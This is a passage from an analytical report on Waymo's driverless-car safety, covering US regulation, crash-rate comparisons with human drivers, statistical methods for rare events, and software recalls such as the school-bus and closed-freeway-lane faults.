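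Federal rules also require companies to report crashes, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note in a 2026 paper that these public reports lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage, but no national rule requires companies to do so. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, supports Waymo's claim to crash less often but warns that the present data aren't enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

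Standards and audits fill only part of the gap. UL 4600 lists many hazards for developers to consider, but leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means. US law doesn't require carmakers to follow the industry's own safety standards. The TÜV SÜD audit of Waymo's remote assistance didn't cover the decision to release software.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

In 2021, Waymo suggested that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, also relies on safety cases. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill, which would override state laws on autonomous vehicles.

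Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a congressional hearing that the draft SELF DRIVE Act didn't require companies to submit their safety cases to regulators routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) said the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the full committee would agree on it. Another House committee had by then approved a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, such as lorries, by 62 votes to 2.

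Safety cases are also hard to fit into American vehicle law. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that federal safety standards must be "stated in objective terms", and that courts enforce this requirement strictly. Waymo's process illustrates the difficulty, because two competent reviewers could read the same twelve results and disagree about whether to launch.

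NHTSA wants to identify the driving skills an autonomous vehicle needs and create tests to measure them, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency plans to seek public comment first and hopes to finish its rules before President Trump's term ends. Later that month, a California congressman proposed national standards for how robotaxis behave around emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026).

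Tests set by NHTSA would let the public judge Waymo's software against a pass mark that Waymo hadn't chosen. But companies could train their software for any test they knew in advance, and a fixed set of tests would miss many situations. The tests would work better as a minimum requirement than as a replacement for Waymo's review.

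## What the mileage record shows and what it cannot show

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rates from its published mileage and its crash reports, without knowing the pass marks it sets for its software. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths and about the software the cars currently run.

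### Crash rates in five areas

The latest figures run through June 2026. In each cell below, Waymo's rate per million miles comes first and the human benchmark second.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Any injury | Airbag fired in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
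| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 |

Overall, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in each of the other two categories. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

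The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts for human drivers. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They were in 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with a predicted 93, which bears on Koopman's worry that a good average could hide harm to pedestrians. Waymo doesn't give separate figures for smaller groups such as road workers.

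### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with the crashes police recorded and the miles people drove in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, yet it would look twice as bad next to a rate of one crash per 200 miles. An average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so using the rate of crashes as the benchmark would make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

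People also don't report every crash. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those benchmarks are probably a little too low, which makes Waymo's reductions look smaller than they are.

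Waymo weights its benchmark, the human crash rate, by where its own cars drive. If human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, they average three. If they did three-quarters of their driving in the centre, they would average five, so five is the fairer benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives that much there. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that does a larger share of its driving then than other drivers do would look somewhat worse than it should.

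### Three crashes against 58

Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death (one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco), compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had. The count is so small that with different luck it could have been one or six.

Statisticians usually model such rare events with a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing *k* events when the long-run average is *m* is *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k*/*k*!. For three events, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.6, the average that would produce three or more events only 2.5% of the time, to 8.8, the average that would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, 8.8 crashes is a rate of about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is at least about 85%.

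The count of serious-injury crashes could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash only after a police report confirms a serious injury and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would be six and the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 0.05, still less than a quarter of the human rate.

Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Atlanta's 100% reduction is based on 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. A fleet that crashed as often as those drivers would still have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

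### Why there is no separate result for deaths

If a fleet averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can rule out any rate above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone could not show that autonomous vehicles were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) goes through the report's numbers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without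 a death, a figure that comes from dividing 3 by the human rate. If the fleet's death rate were really 20% lower than the human one, showing that it was lower at all would take about 5 billion miles, over which about 43 deaths would be expected.

Waymo's 271 million miles almost match the first figure, but fatal crashes occurred during them. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two in roughly the first 127 million miles, and adds that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco in which a Waymo was hit, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles.

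Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, drew a harsher conclusion in Zipper's essay. He compared Waymo's two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, with the national average of about one per 80 million. But this repeats the mistake of mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Raifman's figure for Waymo counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car. If every vehicle were counted that way, the San Francisco death would be counted seven times, once for each vehicle in the crash.

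*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of Waymo's record (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), provides data for a better comparison. In the areas studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two over the same distance. The 95% interval for two events runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's fatal crash rate could be far lower than that of human drivers or more than twice as high.

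Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Waymo's cars were probably in no more than three, because the three serious crashes in its record include any fatal ones. But a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, so it reports them only together with serious injuries.

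Zipper criticises this grouping because data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing than data on deaths. Waymo has a good reason for it, however. If a system caused few serious injuries but many deaths, counting injuries alone would make it look safe. Two of the three serious crashes appear to be the two fatal ones, so the 95% reduction may not also apply to deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than five years from June 2026 to reach that total, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

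### What independent researchers found

Waymo's own staff produced the figures above, so the independent IIHS study is valuable evidence. For that study, Teoh and colleagues used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Federal rules at the time required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a parking gate touching a car, so the researchers first had to make the reports comparable with police data on human drivers.

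Researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because the incidents weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the other 736 to the police. They decided that 159 would or might have been reported, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, its rate is 81% lower.

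The 68% figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which incidents people would report. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. That would be unfair, since human drivers also have minor collisions that they don't report to the police. But the researchers may have counted slightly too few. The percentages in the study imply that police were involved in some way in about 180 of the incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. An error of that size would be far too small to explain the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate.

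Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (4% in the IIHS press release). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles; human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Teoh said there was too little data for an accurate comparison in Austin, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

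San Francisco is more informative because the two human benchmarks differ so much there. IIHS puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive.

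Waymo's weighting is probably fairer, but we can deliberately bias the comparison against the company by using its own count of every alleged injury and the uncorrected human rates from IIHS. Even then, its cars do 47% better in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. This is only a rough check because the periods don't match, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage is real and its size quite uncertain.

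Insurance claims provide another check. A study led by Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, found that over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Unlike the crash counts, liability claims partly reflect who was at fault. However, Waymo employees co-authored these studies, and Waymo's sensor recordings of its crashes may help it defeat claims that another driver would have had to pay.

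### Empty cars and slow streets

Robotaxis carry fewer people on average than ordinary taxis, so fewer occupants can get hurt. Koopman told Zipper that robotaxis should do only a third as much harm to occupants even if they drive equally well. A robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty averages half an occupant. An ordinary taxi carrying one passenger half the time averages one and a half, because the driver is always in the car.

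*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect of empty cars on crash severity, using federal reports on several companies' driverless cars. Among the more severe crashes, 44% caused an injury when somebody was in the driverless car, compared with 14% when it was empty. The figure for human-driven vehicles was 66%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles.

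This bias is substantial, but it can't explain most of Waymo's result. Scaling up Waymo's injury rate as if all its cars had been occupied gives roughly 1.0 per million miles, still about 72% below the benchmark. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags fire whether or not anybody is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS data are consistent with this, since almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting accounts for where in a city its cars drive, but not directly for the speed of each road, so the difference in roads probably still biases the comparison somewhat. The lack of snow in Waymo's cities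 doesn't bias the comparison, because the human drivers there didn't face snow either.

### Which human driver to compare with

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", because people could drive much better than they do. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a good reason to use the average for judging whether a city benefits, but the average is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo home. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter little, since the later Swiss Re study found almost the same reductions when it compared Waymo with only recent models.

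Liu also told Zipper that Waymo controls what it shares and that there has been no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, which came out six months later, partly addresses this criticism, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage behind Waymo's results. But IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash accounts that the companies wrote, and the wording of those accounts can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

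Some harms don't appear in crash data, which is a serious limitation. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University told ABC7 San Francisco that the IIHS study left out unsafe behaviour that didn't cause a collision, and he mentioned the traffic jam that Waymo's cars caused on the Fourth of July. Entering a closed construction zone doesn't count either unless the car hits something.

Zipper also argues that robotaxis could increase total crashes by increasing driving. If they are 20% safer but driving rises by 30%, crashes rise by 4%. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but the actual threshold is much higher. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the human drivers they replaced. Zipper's warning applies mainly to a fleet that is only slightly safer than people.

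### Miles from old software

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software, but passengers ride with only the latest. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous.

The average over the whole record would barely change if a new release were much less safe. Suppose the release had two injury crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's usual rate, and drove 24 million of the 271.3 million miles. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.79, and Waymo could still report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

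Waymo points out that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, such as several manufacturers' automatic braking systems, and that splitting the data by version makes each result less certain. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown quickly. More than half of the miles were indeed driven after the first 127 million. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo has prevented so far, but it is a poor way to check the latest release.

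At Waymo's present scale, restarting the mileage count with each software release would be practical for serious-injury crashes but probably not for fatal ones. By the rule of three, a release needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. If the whole fleet ran that release, this would take less than two and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, it would take 136 million miles without one, or about 23 weeks, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

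### How much earlier miles should count

If a new release is only slightly different from the old one, the old miles still provide some evidence about its safety. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much those miles should count.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, and updates it with the evidence. When events are as rare as deaths, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited belief they can defend. For example, design reviews and simulations might justify 90% confidence that the cars meet some target. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

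Suppose the target is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the assessor wants to show that the cars are at least as safe as people. The most pessimistic prior gives a 90% chance that the rate is exactly on target and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate. Of all the unacceptable rates, that one is the hardest to detect. If *t* is the target rate and *h* the human rate, the confidence after *n* miles without a death is

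0.9*e*^(−*tn*) / (0.9*e*^(−*tn*) + 0.1*e*^(−*hn*)).

Confidence in the target reaches 95% at 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND report. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles.

Waymo can't use the 69 million figure, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. Even one death would be very surprising if the cars were 100 times safer than people, so it makes the bad alternative much more likely. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one death and a stricter claim, that the death rate is about 60% lower than the human rate. They find that the cars would need to drive 3.9 billion miles to support it. Being 100 times safer than people was probably never a realistic target for a count that includes crashes other drivers cause.

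Suppose version A of the software has driven 69 million miles without a death. To use that record as evidence for version B, the assessor also needs some confidence that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, even with A's record behind it, because the assessment of A started with 90% confidence in its design, while the assessment of B starts only with its presumed similarity to A. More miles for A can eventually weaken the case for B. An extremely long clean record suggests that A is almost perfect, and B could then easily be worse than A and also worse than people.

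Waymo's comparison of each release with earlier ones has to supply the confidence that the new release is no worse. If that comparison is weak, hundreds of millions of miles driven by older releases may be poor evidence that the new one is safe. The same calculation applies when the software stays the same but the city changes. In both cases, an assessor needs a specific reason to believe that the new release or city is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same assumption to a vehicle that stays in one city while the seasons change. The assumption might be reasonable going from a wet winter to a dry summer, but hardly from a dry summer to snow.

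*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises work by Bishop and colleagues that connects this approach to staged release. A company starts with little driving, calculates a cautious bound on the chance of a failure over the next stretch, and drives more as the evidence improves the bound. This would give Waymo's caps on miles a mathematical basis, though Waymo has not said it calculates them this way.

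Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious calculations can be dangerously optimistic when the data lack detail. Their example is an onboard monitor that either allows a proposed manoeuvre or intervenes, much like Waymo's validation layer. It can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. If the log records only the number of failures, the assessor can't tell how many were dangerous, and assumptions that seem conservative don't reliably make up for the missing detail.

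## Failures found on the road and how well they were repaired

Waymo's crash record leaves out most mistakes that don't end in a collision. Recall notices and federal investigations describe some of these mistakes, and later events show whether the repairs worked. Some faults have apparently not returned, but Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company had changed the software to prevent it.

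In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and explains how it will fix it. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it has sometimes finished the repair before filing the recall notice.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing where drivers can't see them. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a fault that its own update had introduced.

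Waymo explained the cause in a notice filed in December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path.

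Neither part was unreasonable by itself. The fault occurred because the developers had not fully specified the rule that a car should keep out of a bus's way unless the bus requires it to stay put. The repair gave staying put the higher priority.

Waymo has not explained why its tests missed this. Its collision avoidance tests would probably not catch it, because a car that passes a bus illegally usually hits nothing. Waymo also checks whether its cars obey traffic rules, but those checks probably included too few such encounters, or none in which the new predictions caused a problem. Earlier releases had the same feature without the fault, so years of driving with them did not reveal it. Koopman wants companies to restart their mileage count after this kind of change.

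Monitoring worked better than testing. It picked up the first event, and in October engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The first repair came 44 days after the first known event, and by then the cars had begun to receive traffic citations, eventually 12 in total. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a single incident in Atlanta, reasoning that there had probably been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

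### The violations after the repair

The violations continued after Waymo filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by then and about two dozen by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses picked up and dropped off children, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo's cars were evidently still driving during those hours in January.

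At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order companies to change anything, used video to reconstruct what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and four human drivers then passed the bus. Meanwhile, the car had sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out, followed by another human driver.

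The November repair may well have worked here, because the car waited until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and only then drove past the bus while children were boarding. Tests of the software alone could not have revealed this fault, which arose from the interaction between the car and the assistant. The incident also weakens Waymo's claim that its cars don't need remote staff for anything safety-critical. The car requested help because its software was uncertain, so the software had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

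The NTSB also lists a 14 January incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another passing on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which reviews whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

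Violations per mile could still have fallen a lot after the update, even if most of the violations came later. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas NHTSA had almost a year after the repair to find more incidents, and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly tripled in that time. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

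Investigators have not yet concluded why the violations continued. NHTSA's query is still open and is not a finding that the repair failed. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He already considered the December recall incomplete, and NHTSA's later findings support that view.

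Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in one school year and that people committed the vast majority, but there are also far more human drivers than Waymos. If Waymo's cars committed 24 of 4,000 violations, their share would be 0.6%. They would have done better than people only if they made up more than 0.6% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and Waymo has not published that figure.

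### Closed freeway lanes

The entries into freeway construction zones are a clearer case of a failed repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs in April 2026 and entered closures that road agencies had planned in advance. Waymo then improved the fleet's information about closures and its response to them, but cars still entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May.

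Waymo attributed the May entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in how the cars ranked priorities, as with the school buses, and the second would be a fault in perception. Different cars may have had different faults, but Waymo still did not specify this in the notice it filed on 2 July, after it had updated the whole fleet.

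The update covered both possibilities. Waymo made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Driverless cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first of them received the update.

According to Rivers, Waymo then counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, two days before California's ban took effect. No one was hurt in any of the 11 incidents. Waymo filed a second recall that month, covering the whole fleet. It had no final remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

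Testing a repair is harder when engineers don't know the cause of the fault. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence needs about 300 closures in a row without a failure. A 1% rate would still be too high for a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week, because its cars would enter about ten of them. Simulation can easily supply thousands of closures, but they test the repair only if they include whatever confuses the software. Engineers who don't know that the trouble comes from, for example, widely spaced cones beside fast traffic may run thousands of simulated tests that all leave it out.

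Waymo can work around a software fault by restricting where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This required knowing where floods were likely, but not why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The restriction is a reliable repair if the flood forecasts are good, though it leaves the fault in the software. When Waymo filed the notice in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

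Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which something temporarily blocked a car's view of a police officer whose directions it had been obeying, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had evidently recognised the officer's signals at first, so the fault was probably in remembering an instruction rather than in reading a gesture. A test with the officer in plain view throughout would not have revealed it. Waymo completed this update on 6 November, too recently to know whether it has worked.

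### One error in many cars

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that put it across two lanes. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

When Waymo announced its first recall in February 2024, it explained that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck were persistently out of line with each other. The software presumably relied too much on the direction the pickup was facing. Vehicles are rarely towed this way, so it's easy to see how the tests missed the fault. Waymo began updating the fleet nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January. Its later recalls concern other faults, so this repair seems to have worked, although the situation is rare enough that a faulty repair could go unnoticed.

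The second collision matters more than the damage suggests. If independent drivers each had a 1% chance of misjudging the pickup, two in a row would do so once in 10,000 times. But if one car misjudges it because of how its software works, a second car with the same software will probably do the same under similar conditions.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 affected many more cars at once. It left about a third of the city without electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Waymos stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars being unable to operate without traffic signals. Waymo gave a more specific account a few days later, writing that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and that its cars crossed more than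 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late.

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible precaution can fail this way. Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help an hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. That is about 13 requests a minute, and 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If the traffic lights go out and each car sends a request every four minutes, the assistants receive 200 a minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a request will wait more than four minutes for an answer, probably while stopped in an intersection.

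Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed this failure, because the car would have sent its confirmation request, received a quick reply and driven on. Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including its staff, under a load it had never experienced. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It changed the software to account for a wider power cut, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively.

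Reducing the requests relieves the staff, but it also removes a check that Waymo once considered worth having, so the new software has to be right more often without help. Only another power cut of similar size will show whether the change is enough. Waymo's cars caused a traffic jam on the Fourth of July, which suggests that crowds of stuck robotaxis remain a problem, though the cause may have been different.

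### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo presented the collision as evidence of the software's benefit, not as a fault it needed to repair.

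That comparison probably takes the Waymo's approach speed as given, but a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. At constant braking, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes the same distance as stopping from about 15.9 miles per hour (17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²). A car approaching at slightly under 16 miles per hour would therefore have stopped just short of the child, if the child had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked as hard.

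This doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast, because in hindsight a driver could avoid almost any collision by having gone a little slower. But the car had good reason to be cautious. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and is investigating whether the car was cautious enough there. The NTSB is also investigating, and neither agency had published a conclusion by November 2026.

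### What one repair for every car is worth

Waymo can repair a fault in every car at once. This is an advantage over human drivers, because when one driver learns from passing a school bus illegally, other drivers don't learn from that mistake. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days after finding the school bus fault, and restricted the whole fleet in less than a day after the flood.

However, an update can spread a mistake as quickly as a repair. The August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault to every driverless car that ran it, and the recall notice lists the defect in 100% of vehicles. A fleet-wide repair also depends on engineers knowing what went wrong. It seems to have worked for the towed pickup, where Waymo identified one cause and the situation was unusual. It has worked less well for school buses and closed lanes, which the cars meet often and can mishandle in several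 ways. Even correctly diagnosing one fault doesn't rule out another that causes the same behaviour, as the wrong answer from Michigan showed.

Waymo also replies that its cars have a very low injury rate despite these failures. When it announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. This is relevant to whether the cars should stay on the road, because removing them would shift more trips to human drivers, who also pass school buses.

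But the injury rate is almost useless for judging the repair. If, for illustration, one illegal passing in 10,000 injured a child, two dozen passings would cause 0.0024 injuries on average, so the crash record would look the same whether or not Waymo had fixed the fault. Waymo argued in its recall notice that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but no sensor on the car can detect a child who is completely hidden behind the bus, and the child in Santa Monica also came out from behind a vehicle. To judge the repair, we need to know how many stopped buses the cars meet and how many they pass, before and after the update. Waymo probably has these counts, and publishing them would settle much of the dispute.

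### Uber, Cruise and the organisation behind the software

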